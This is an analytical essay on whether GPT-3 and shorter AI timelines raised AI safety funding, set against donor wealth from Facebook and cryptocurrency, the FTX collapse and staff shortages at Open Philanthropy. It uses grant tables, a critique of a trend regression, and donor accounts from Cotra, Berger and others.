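Five commitments show how much the choice of accounting matters. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It committed $55 million over five years to CSET, a Washington think tank, in 2019, and another $38.9 million over three years in 2021. Also in 2021, it committed $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2022 it awarded $14.5 million for deep learning research, mostly for projects of up to two years.

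The table totals these five commitments in two ways. The middle column counts each award in full in the year it was made, as grant databases do. The last column divides each award into equal yearly amounts, starting that year.

| Year | Counted when awarded | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2018 | 0 | $10 million |
| 2019 | $55 million | $21 million |
| 2020 | 0 | $11 million |
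| 2021 | $50 million | $26 million |
| 2022 | $14 million | $33 million |
| 2023 | 0 | $33 million |

On the usual accounting, Open Philanthropy seems to lose interest in AI in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and regain it in 2021. If each award is instead divided equally across the years of its term, the total still dips in 2020, when the OpenAI money had run out, but then rises to three times that level. The equal division is a simplification. CSET's second award came in August 2021, for example, so some of that money belongs in 2024.

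CSET's second award accounts for $13 million of the $15 million increase between 2020 and 2021. Because that award extended support that began before GPT-3, most of the increase does not look like a response to the model.

The smoother column shows roughly how much work donors were paying for in a given year. It is less useful here because we want to know when funders changed their minds, and they do that when they make an award. Spreading the money over several years moves part of a 2021 decision into 2022 and 2023, where it could be mistaken for a reaction to later events.

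Setting the largest awards aside also reduces the distortion. Without those of $11 million or more, Open Philanthropy's AI grants averaged about $17 million a year from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 they came to about $44 million, more than two and a half times that average, even after removing both the deep learning round and $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI. No single grant accounts for the increase. The increase had begun by the autumn of 2021, since the $17 million average includes a grant of over $9 million from that November.

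The number of awards rose too. By a July 2022 count, Open Philanthropy had made 107 AI grants in its whole history, which is at most about 15 a year up to the end of 2021, compared with 47 in 2022. Several of the 47 were for $50,000 or less, so part of the increase reflects a new willingness to fund individuals and very small projects. Still, the breadth of the growth is the best sign in the totals that something had changed by 2022. The cause is unclear, because more staff, more organisations to fund, richer donors and greater alarm about AI would all produce the same growth.

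### A trend line through seven years

That count of 107 comes from *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), an analysis Grilo did as a paid work trial at Epoch AI. Grilo adjusted the grants for inflation, added them up by year and fitted a straight line to the totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.34 million a year, in 2020 dollars, with a standard error of $4.88 million. It accounts for about 42% of the variation in the yearly totals.

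The p-value is 0.114, meaning that if Open Philanthropy's giving had no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. Grilo subtracts the p-value from one and reports roughly 90% confidence that the yearly amount had grown. This is a common misreading, since a p-value is calculated by assuming there is no trend and so cannot give the probability that there is one.

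A 95% confidence interval is more informative. Seven points leave five degrees of freedom once a line has used up two, and the multiplier for five degrees of freedom is 2.571:

9.34 ± 2.571 × 4.88 = −3.2 to +21.9

The data are compatible with giving that shrank by as much as $3 million a year or grew by as much as $22 million a year. Few people who know the history would believe the low end, since Open Philanthropy had barely begun funding AI in 2015, but that judgement relies on knowledge from outside the regression.

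A break after GPT-3 is harder to detect than a trend, because the analyst has to use the same seven numbers to estimate both the old trend and any departure from it. The published figures are enough to calculate how large a break would have had to be for the analyst to detect it.

1. The seven years lie 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 years from their midpoint, and the squares of those distances add up to 28. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 28 gives the typical distance of a year's total from the line, about $26 million.
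2. Suppose giving jumped to a new level in 2020 and stayed there through 2021. With so few points, the standard error of the estimated jump is about 1.37 times that scatter, or $35 million.
3. Estimating the jump uses up another degree of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 2.776. The jump would have to reach about $98 million a year to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The answer is the same if the jump came only in 2021. Grilo's line passes through about $50 million in 2020, so this test would have detected a change only if Open Philanthropy had roughly tripled its AI grants. It would probably have missed a doubling, which would have been a dramatic response to GPT-3. The absence of a significant break is therefore no evidence against GPT-3's influence.

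Slow grantmaking and uneven grant sizes make the records harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy took about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper to invite proposals on deep learning, and nearly two years to award the money. If that pace is typical, most of any response would fall in 2022, after the series ends. Thomas Kwa, a reader, suspected that grant sizes did not follow a normal distribution, and Grilo then found that a lognormal one fitted well. This means that most grants are modest and a few are very large, so yearly totals vary widely even when a funder's intentions stay the same.

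Grilo also looked for a trend in the size of individual grants, which gives many more data points than the yearly totals. The average grant shrank by about $0.26 million a year, but the standard error was $0.42 million, so this is indistinguishable from no change. More years of data would make a trend in the yearly totals easier to detect, but those years would also include ChatGPT, the collapse of FTX and other events whose effects a regression on yearly totals could not separate from those of GPT-3.

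### The call for work on deep learning

The grants' purposes are a different kind of evidence, because a donor whose fortune doubles has no particular reason to favor neural network research.

On 28 October 2021, Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals that looks like a direct response to GPT-3. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the main text, asked for research on AI alignment, the problem of building systems more capable than their designers that still try to do what the designers intended. Beckstead and Bergal limited the request to scenarios in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Anyone could apply, for up to $1 million over up to two years, by 10 January 2022. The request had four parts:

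- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward, or abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow.
- Techniques for enhancing human feedback, so that people can train a model on tasks they would struggle to judge unaided.
- Interpretability, which means working out how a network produces its results from its internal structure.
- Truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

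Beckstead and Bergal expected applicants, particularly those working on feedback and truthfulness, to want language models. They pointed to two that anyone could download and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. GPT-3's ability to do addition also resembles the unexpectedly emerging abilities that concerned them, though their request did not cite that result.

Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), an index to the request for proposals, credits Cotra as a co-author of the part on human feedback and Steinhardt as a co-author of the part on measuring risks. Cotra was therefore helping to shape grants for work on large models ten months before she published her revised timeline. This is the clearest sign in the grant records that forecasts and funding could affect each other without anyone publishing anything, though it does not show whether the forecast or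 the funding came first in her thinking.

According to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 in April 2022, a fifth of its AI total for the year. It named 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities, and the awards averaged about $600,000. Seven recipients worked on human feedback and seven on truthfulness, the two areas most likely to need language models. Only two worked on measuring and forecasting risks.

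The sum has since grown. Open Philanthropy later put it at $15.7 million, and Good Ventures now lists $16.6 million, updated in May 2025. Several names have also been added to or removed from the list of recipients. A 2022 total compiled today will therefore be slightly larger than one compiled in 2022, even though no new decision was made that year.

### Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety

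Redwood Research, a Berkeley laboratory founded in 2021, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy that November and $10.7 million in August 2022. The two grants total more than the whole deep learning round. In an early project, Redwood tried to train a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, as practice for making more powerful systems avoid a forbidden outcome with near-perfect reliability.

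Redwood's work depended on language models good enough to write a story, and in that sense it followed from GPT-3. But Redwood did not exist in 2019, so Open Philanthropy's grants to it may reflect the arrival of a promising team as much as a new preference for its subject. The grants were also general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit, so Redwood largely chose its own projects.

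We can learn even less from the last large AI award of 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.16 million grant in November to a San Francisco group that does technical research and recruits people to the field. The group works on many kinds of catastrophic risk from AI, and the grant's stated purpose doesn't mention language models. ChatGPT came too late to explain the award, and the FTX bankruptcy that month could have influenced it only if Open Philanthropy decided quickly.

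### Subjects as evidence

The deep learning round is better evidence of GPT-3's influence than any yearly total, because a rise in wealth doesn't explain why its organizers chose the subject, the reasons they wrote down or their plans for the use of OpenAI's models.

The emphasis had shifted since the previous year. In December 2020, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* described Open Philanthropy's policy grants as concerned with transformative AI, without assuming any particular architecture. It even considered the possibility that narrow systems could cause a catastrophe if Russia and the United States used them to automate the command of nuclear weapons. By October 2021, Beckstead and Bergal were asking specifically about large neural networks. The two documents came from different programmes, though, and policy grantmakers have less need to decide what kind of AI is coming.

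The difficulty is that Open Philanthropy was already betting on neural networks. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. From 2018 it also paid for fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning, and the sums in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* do not rise after GPT-3:

| Class | Award |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | $1.0 million |
| 2022 | $1.8 million |

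The ideas in the request were not new either. Christiano, Amodei and others had published a method for training neural networks from human judgements in 2017, and Olah had spent years on interpretability. Open Philanthropy had relied on advice from all three, so it might have issued much the same request even if GPT-3 had been a disappointment, although there would have been far less basis for the part on truthfulness.

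The change in support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for mathematical work on idealised agents, looks sharper. Open Philanthropy was supporting MIRI in 2019, but none of the 47 awards in 2022 went to it. There is a competing explanation here too, since MIRI had received nearly $20 million from cryptocurrency donors in 2021 and had less need of the money.

Explicit spending on language models was also small. Four of the 2022 awards mention language models in their titles. They total $1.2 million, less than 2% of the year's spending, and the largest was $562,128 for a Northeastern University project on how the models work internally. The true amount was higher, because the deep learning round and Redwood paid for much more work of the same kind. But about a third of the money went to policy groups and to the MIT research on trends in AI, which would have made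 sense whatever kind of model was prominent at the time.

Applicants also change their subjects. By 2021 anyone studying how machines handle language was likely to be using large models, so a funder who chose the best proposals would have funded mostly projects that used them. An open request makes this explanation hard to rule out, because who wins depends on who applied. The text of the request is better evidence of Open Philanthropy's thinking than the list of winners, because its staff wrote the text before they saw any proposals.

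GPT-3 could also have influenced these grants as a research tool. In 2018, models could barely answer a question, so nobody could do much to make them truthful. By 2021, models produced fluent falsehoods, and researchers could measure how often and try to fix it. Even a grantmaker who thought transformative AI was 40 years away would have had good reason to fund those experiments, because they had only just become possible. The change of subject is therefore much better evidence that GPT-3 influenced funding directly than that it did so by first shortening the funders' timelines.

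### The same funder since 2022

The sums at issue now look small. The table lists Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, including those made after it was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

| Year | AI safety grants |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021, average | $44 million |
| 2022 | $72 million |
| 2023 | $46 million |
| 2024 | $64 million |
| 2025 | About $400 million |
| 2026, expected | About $1 billion |

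The last two figures are estimates. The 2025 figure covers 226 published grants and includes a fund for global catastrophic risks that is not confined to AI, so its definition is somewhat broader than in earlier years, but it omits some grants that are unpublished. Even after allowing generously for the broader definition, the increase is several times larger than any between 2017 and 2022.

Individual programmes have grown too. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for technical proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million within five months, nearly three times what it first awarded in the 2022 round. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos, a group that trains and recruits people for AI safety, $50 million for two years, which is more than Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2023.

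The Survival and Flourishing Fund has grown more slowly. It allocated $34.3 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI (JuanGarcia, 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). The grants it lists for 2026 total about $63 million across all causes, of which Dustin Moskovitz supplied about $29 million. He is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, so the two funders' totals no longer show how many independent donors the field has.

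*Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced a database covering the whole field, with $2.8 billion of funding from more than 700 funders since 2003. The total includes estimates of unpublished sums and some grants for other causes, such as animal welfare.

Grilo's line was a poor forecast, too high for 2024 and far too low for 2025. Extended forward and adjusted for inflation, it implied about $93 million for 2024, when Open Philanthropy gave $64 million, and $105 million for 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave about four times that. Metaculus users had expected only $70 million in 2025. The only break in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals that is obvious without a statistical test came in 2025, five years after GPT-3.

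## Where the new money of 2021 and 2022 came from

Between 2015 and mid-2021, the wealth that donors had set aside for effective altruism more than quadrupled. Most of the increase came after the start of 2020, because Facebook shares and cryptocurrency businesses rose in value. Growth in dollars alone is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 or shorter timelines raised funding.

### The $46 billion estimate

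In July 2021, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated in the organization's article *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. This was wealth they had said they would give, not money already granted. The total covered every cause, from malaria nets to AI.

| Donors | Committed, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 22.5 | 90% of a $25 billion fortune |
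| FTX founders | 16.5 | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's stake in the exchange |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | About $100 million a year, continued indefinitely |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, perhaps much too low |
| Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs | 0.8 | A quarter of the $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, less 80% for people who drop out |
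| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |

Two fortunes make up 85% of the total, and the second, from FTX, was very new. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion in April 2021. In July, private investors bought shares at a price that valued FTX at $18 billion, and his estimated fortune rose to $16.2 billion. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that the founders would drive the price down if they tried to sell much of their stake.

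Todd described all the figures as extremely rough and thought the total could be off by $10 billion. One line doesn't match its note, since $100 million a year at his 4% discount rate is worth $2.5 billion, not $3.3 billion. Estimates of the largest fortune, Moskovitz's, also differed. Moskovitz said in November 2022 that Forbes, which Todd had relied on, was by then reporting about half of Bloomberg's figure, and that Bloomberg's was close to right.

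Todd guessed that committed funds were about $10 billion in 2015, which implies growth of 37% a year over five years. The period was closer to six years, which lowers annual growth to about 29%. FTX accounts for nearly half of the increase, but the total would have roughly tripled without it.

Todd thought the growth had come mostly in the last year or two. MacAskill (2022) supports this in *EA and the current funding situation*, which put Open Philanthropy's potential assets at $14 billion in about May 2020. If that figure is right, they had grown by $8.5 billion by the time of Todd's estimate. Adding FTX's $16.5 billion, nearly all of it also recent, gives $25 billion, or about 70% of the increase since 2015. GPT-3 appeared at the start of the same period, so a later rise in giving would have followed both the model's release and the growth in available money.

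Grants had not kept up with the money committed. Todd estimated that donors gave about $420 million a year, a little under 1% of the committed total. In a 2020 survey of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that donors should give away 3% a year. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to donate everything within their lifetimes, which Todd thought would soon require about $1 billion a year. That plan required their giving to rise steeply in the early 2020s, whatever happened in AI.

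### FTX and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried decided at 20, about seven years before he founded FTX, to earn as much as he could and give it away. According to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*, he had first planned to work on animal welfare, until the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that he earn money to donate instead. He made this commitment long before GPT-3 was released, but only had the means to keep it afterwards. It is unclear when he became concerned about AI.

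In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its areas of interest included AI, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill was on its team. Four months earlier, Beckstead had co-written Open Philanthropy's request for work on deep learning.

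The fund gave money away in three ways. Its staff chose some projects themselves. They held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. They also gave over 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported 262 grants and investments in the first four months. Their totals show that the choice of AI depended heavily on who was choosing:

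| Who chose | All causes | AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | $31 million | $11 million | 35% |
| Staff, from the open call | $27 million | $5 million | 19% |
| Staff, from their own search | $73 million | About $5 million | 7% |
| Total | $132 million | $20 million | 15% |

Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Many of these regrantors came from circles where people already worried about AI, and FTX gave them a budget. This pattern fits the wealth explanation, in which new money lets people act on old concerns, but it is limited evidence. The staff picked the regrantors and may have left AI to them on purpose, and some of the $34 million that the fund categorized as effective altruism probably helped AI safety too.

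Some of the projects depended on recent technology, including the largest regrant, $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Others would have made sense in 2018, such as $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students at Cornell to work on alignment theory. The fund also offered up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine-learning safety, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students, mostly in the same field.

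The Future Fund usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, while Open Philanthropy took about six months from its call for deep learning proposals to the awards. A regrant's date is therefore close to the date someone decided to make it. But the fund had no grantmaking record before 2022, so nobody can compare its choices with what the same donors would have done before GPT-3.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It leaves out later grants because many recipients had to return money paid in the three months before FTX's bankruptcy. The estimate could still be too high if the fund never paid some of what it had promised. The fund's leaders resigned in November, saying that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses behind the money and expected the fund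 to be unable to honour many of its grants (Fortune, 2022). The $32 million was about 0.2% of the $16.5 billion that Todd had counted as committed by FTX's founders.

### The investment in Anthropic

FTX put far more money into one AI company than into all its AI safety grants. It had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, as part of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees.

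An investor in Anthropic receives shares and can sell them, and the company could use the money to build more powerful models as well as to make them safe. Adding this one purchase of shares to the grants that Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund made in 2022 raises the total for AI safety from about $104 million to about $604 million. The purchase suggests that the buyers expected AI to become valuable, but many investors with no interest in safety expected the same.

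### Gifts in dog-themed coins

The largest gift of 2021 went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers to humanity. It came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, but its size is weak evidence of how worried he was. He gave Shiba Inu and similar joke currencies, which their developers had sent to his wallet in large quantities, hoping to use his name as advertising, according to MEXC's account of Buterin's explanation. The price of these currencies then soared in the spring of 2021.

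Buterin gave much of this windfall away at once. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, valued his gift to an Indian relief fund at $1.2 billion, nearly twice the $665 million usually quoted for his gift to the Future of Life Institute. Both figures are the number of coins multiplied by a price that no one could have got for all of them.

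Buterin expected the institute to raise between $10 million and $25 million from its share, according to MEXC's 2026 article on the donation. He therefore thought he was giving about as much as a large Open Philanthropy grant. The institute raised about $500 million, at least 20 times his estimate, because demand for the coins was unexpectedly high.

The gift also did little to raise annual grants. The institute used some of it for fellowships named after Buterin for young AI safety researchers, and moved towards political advocacy, which Buterin has since criticised. One estimate in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the institute's AI safety grants in 2024 at only about $5 million. Adding the full $665 million to AI safety funding for 2021 would therefore treat the institute's assets as a year's spending.

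MIRI received two cryptocurrency gifts in the same boom, $15.6 million from an anonymous investor and about $4 million from Buterin. The anonymous donor fixed the pace of spending at $2.5 million a year for four years, with the remainder in 2025. Both donors had already given to MIRI in 2017, so they were concerned about AI more than two years before GPT-3 appeared. After becoming much richer in 2021, they gave MIRI several times more than before.

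### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is the clearest case of a funder whose wealth and concern about AI both predated 2020. He helped build Skype, which eBay bought in 2005, and in 2012 he co-founded a centre at Cambridge University to study threats to human survival. He later made further gains from cryptocurrency.

Tallinn tied his giving to cryptocurrency prices. In 2020 he pledged to donate each year at least the value of 20,000 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, at that year's lowest price. The minimum therefore rises with the price of ether, even if his AI timeline hasn't changed. The pledge doesn't explain all of his giving, since he gave about $44 million for 2023, when the minimum was about $24 million.

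AI safety grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, rose to about $30 million in 2023, from an average of $6 million in earlier years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts his fortune at $900 million, so the 2023 grants were over 3% of it. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year were about 0.4% of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth. The difference shows that a donor's wealth only weakly determines how much they spend on AI safety.

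Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, Buterin and MIRI's anonymous donor were all funding work on AI risk before GPT-3 existed. Bankman-Fried may not have been, but he had long since promised to give his money away. So none of the main donors of 2021 and 2022 seems to have become a donor because of GPT-3, though it may have led them or their advisers to spend more of their money on AI risk.

### The comparison with global health

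If donors were simply richer, their giving should also have risen for causes unrelated to AI, and at Open Philanthropy it did. Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported $300 million of support in 2021 for charities recommended by GiveWell, up from $100 million in 2020. These charities hand out mosquito nets, treat children for worms and fortify flour. In May 2022 they planned to double Open Philanthropy's total giving that year and triple it by 2025. MacAskill wrote in the same month that the movement's largest increase was in global health.

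Progress in language models cannot explain why support for malaria nets tripled. The increase shows that Open Philanthropy would have been giving far more by 2022 even if GPT-3 had failed, but not how it would have divided the extra money.

Dividing total giving by cause gives a rough answer. Open Philanthropy gave away about $2.8 billion from 2017 to 2023, of which $336 million went to AI safety. Taking out its reported totals for the last two years leaves these averages:

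| Period | Total giving per year | AI safety per year | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | About $280 million | $44 million | 16% |
| 2022 | $650 million | $72 million | 11% |
| 2023 | $750 million | $46 million | 6% |

In 2022 total giving was about 2.3 times its earlier average, while AI's share of it fell to about 0.7 times its earlier level. Multiplied together, these give the whole increase in AI safety grants, to about 1.6 times their earlier level. On these figures, the growth came entirely from a larger budget. Counting grants for building the effective altruism movement would raise AI's share in every period, but probably not enough to reverse the trend for 2023.

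AI progress could still have had an extra effect, because the two causes cannot absorb money equally fast. A malaria charity can buy more nets next year, while an AI safety funder may have to wait for someone to start a research group. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, explained that the size and number of good opportunities had been the main limit on Open Philanthropy's spending on long-term risks. If that is right, extra wealth alone would have raised AI grants only a little, and GPT-3 could have raised them further by drawing in researchers and giving them experiments to run.

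The two causes also respond differently to a change in the budget. Open Philanthropy sets a minimum amount of good that a dollar must do, which it calls its bar. Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that global health projects cluster near the bar, while projects on catastrophic risks range from far above it to far below. Suppose a funder has ten health projects that each do between 9 and 11 units of good per dollar, and ten AI projects that do 10, 20 and so on up to 100. A bar of 9 admits all twenty. Raising it to 12 eliminates every health project but only one AI project. A richer donor can lower the bar, so health grants should rise much faster than AI grants when fortunes grow, and fall much faster when they shrink.

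Berger also reported that grants for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and movement-building as well as AI, had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while total giving roughly tripled. This is weaker evidence of an effect specific to these risks than it seems, because the 2019 figure must be unusually low. If it included the $55 million for the think tank CSET, seven times that figure would be at least $385 million. But Open Philanthropy gave about $650 million in 2022, and $350 million of it went to GiveWell's charities, which leaves only about $300 million for everything else. So the comparison must leave CSET out of 2019 or count something other than dollars awarded.

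Another check is whether grants follow the donor's fortune from year to year. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted Moskovitz's wealth against Open Philanthropy's annual grants and saw little correlation. A commenter saw a fairly strong correlation in the same chart, with 2018 as the only exception. Both readings are reasonable because the chart covers so few years and grants follow wealth after a delay.

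### When the fortunes shrank

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, collapsed. FTX's failure removed most of the other large fortune behind AI safety funding. In the same year, Cotra, Lifland and others published earlier dates for advanced AI, and ChatGPT was released. AI safety funding should therefore have risen in 2023 if timelines determined spending, but fallen if wealth did.

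It fell. The table covers the three largest sources:

| Source of AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $72 million | $46 million |
| Future Fund | $32 million | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | At most $18 million | $30 million |
| Total | At most $122 million | $76 million |

The $18 million is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for all causes in 2022. The combined total fell by about 31% if the fund's AI grants that year were at their earlier average of $6 million, and by up to 38% if they were higher. The loss of the Future Fund contributed more to the fall than Open Philanthropy's reduction did.

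This supports the wealth explanation for FTX, where no other cause is needed, but the evidence for Open Philanthropy is much weaker. Its total giving rose from over $650 million to over $750 million in the year after its assets halved, so a lack of cash cannot have forced it to cut AI grants. Without the deep learning round and the MIT research on trends in AI, its AI grants for 2022 would have totaled about $44 million, slightly less than in 2023. Removing the largest awards from both years would be fairer, but the calculation shows that the decline could be due to the timing of large awards.

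Open Philanthropy also stopped making most new commitments on long-term risks on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX's bankruptcy. Inside Philanthropy reported that Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month. It ended early in 2023, by which time staff had raised the bar for these grants, partly because of lower wealth. Berger also wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX period.

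Staffing was another limit. The number of people making grants on catastrophic risks had only doubled while the grants grew sevenfold, and Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work on AI safety himself. Berger described the 2023 expansion as more about hiring than funding. A funder can become more alarmed about AI and still give less for a year because it has too few people to read applications.

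FTX's collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. Its staff had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars, and losing it cut the funding they expected for work on catastrophic risks by more than half. By default, they assume that the good a field achieves grows with the logarithm of its funding, so halving the funding doubles the value of an additional dollar.

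The same link had worked in the other direction while FTX was rich. FTX's promises made money look abundant, so Open Philanthropy lowered its bar for grants and helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford. Berger later wrote that the purchase would not have met the higher bar, and Open Philanthropy asked for the building to be sold. FTX thus influenced the grants of 2022 partly through what other funders expected it to give, and its own grant records don't show that influence.

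After the losses, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to GiveWell's charities but planned to spend more on catastrophic risks. It had intended to give GiveWell's charities $500 million in 2022, gave them $350 million, and then decided to return to the 2020 level of $100 million a year. GiveWell attributed the cut to smaller assets and a shift in strategy towards other opportunities. For catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. A fall in wealth that affected every cause equally could not explain both decisions. But two of the three reasons Berger gave for the shift were financial: the fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets and the loss of the Future Fund. The third was the sudden prominence of AI.

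## What funders said they believed and why they spent

Grant records and share prices show what funders bought and could afford, but we can only infer funders' reasons from them. In August and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, staff at Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund published their views on timelines and what those views meant for spending. Three years later, in a public argument about who had been right, people close to the funders added much more from memory.

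### Cotra's claim that money was not the limit

When Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, she wrote that, in theory, Open Philanthropy's budget should now favour AI over other risks, such as biological ones. But she added that "this doesn't in fact bind us", because Open Philanthropy would have liked to spend more on AI even under her old forecast. Its spending was limited more by a shortage of people to find and assess grants than by money.

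A funder spends the smaller of what it would like to give and what its staff can assess. Suppose it would like to give $150 million a year under its old timelines and $250 million under shorter ones, but its staff can assess only $70 million of proposals. It gives $70 million either way. Shorter timelines raise its grants only if they lead it to hire more grantmakers or assess proposals less carefully.

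Cotra expected her new dates to matter more in conversation. She thought she and others who had changed their minds would be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to AI safety. That could lead to more grants years later by producing more applicants and grantmakers, but nobody could trace the increase back to a forecast.

She published this three months before ChatGPT was released, so she was not writing with hindsight. But she had some reason to want it to be true, because if money was not what limited the field, then her 2020 forecast, whose dates she now thought were too late, had done little harm.

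### The people who made technical grants

Later staff accounts largely support her on the shortage of people. Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, an appeal for job applicants, described who had handled Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research:

| Period | Who handled the grants |
|---|---|
| At first | Daniel Dewey |
| By about 2019 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson |
| By 2020 or 2021 | Nick Beckstead, who managed Dewey, Olsson and half of Asya Bergal's time |
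| After all three full-time staff left in 2021 | Karnofsky for larger grants, Bergal for smaller ones |
| From October or November 2022 | Cotra |

When Cotra wrote that capacity was the limit, nobody was in overall charge of Open Philanthropy's technical grants. In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she called the portfolio "somewhat orphaned" and said that some of the people who ran it had left for the FTX Foundation, the charity behind the Future Fund. Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, was one of the three who left. FTX therefore brought new money into AI safety but also drew away some of the few people with experience making grants in the field.

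Forecasting and grantmaking were also surprisingly separate. Cotra joined in 2016 and had led no grants when she published either of her forecasts, though she had helped write the 2021 request for work on deep learning. She made her first grants after FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost promised funding. She made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She told 80,000 Hours that Karnofsky had been the main source of demand for research on timelines, and that under other leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do it.

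She also recalled that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. If she is right, a new median date would hardly have affected how staff assessed a proposal, though it could have affected the size of the budget or the topics on which they invited proposals.

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022. She noted that this was considerably more than in the several years before, although fewer people were doing the work. Spending probably rose because a few decisions covered most of the money. A staff shortage limits how many projects a funder can investigate, but one person can still approve a $10 million grant. The deep learning round and the August 2022 grant to Redwood Research add up to $25.2 million, about as much as Cotra's whole estimate.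 Open Philanthropy made other technical grants that year, so her figure must be rough or leave some of them out. Beckstead had started the deep learning round before he left, and Karnofsky handled the Redwood grant himself.

If Open Philanthropy's leaders had become much more alarmed about timelines in 2020 or 2021, they would also have had good reason to replace the departing grantmakers quickly. But Cotra did not begin recruiting for technical grants until early 2023, and the large public hiring round came that autumn. This suggests either that her new timeline had not yet made technical grantmaking an urgent priority for the organisation or that suitable people were very hard to find.

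Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second team for technical grants at Open Philanthropy, partly blamed the difficulty of hiring. He agreed that its grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". But when he and his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. When projects are scarce, extra staff help only if they can get new ones started.

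Cotra's later experience suggests that funders can sometimes attract projects worth funding by asking for them. In late 2023 she requested proposals for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, and described in detail what a good test would look like. She told 80,000 Hours that this one request led to $25 million in grants, as much as she estimated for all technical grants in 2022. By then the field was larger and ChatGPT had drawn many more researchers to it, so the same request might have attracted fewer applicants in 2021.

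### The Future Fund's odds

The Future Fund had more ways to give money quickly, including its regrantors, so a change of belief could have affected its grants sooner. On 23 September 2022, a month after Cotra's revision, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, published the probabilities behind its interest in AI. They offered $500,000 for an argument that moved any of these probabilities far enough:

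| Claim | Current estimate | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
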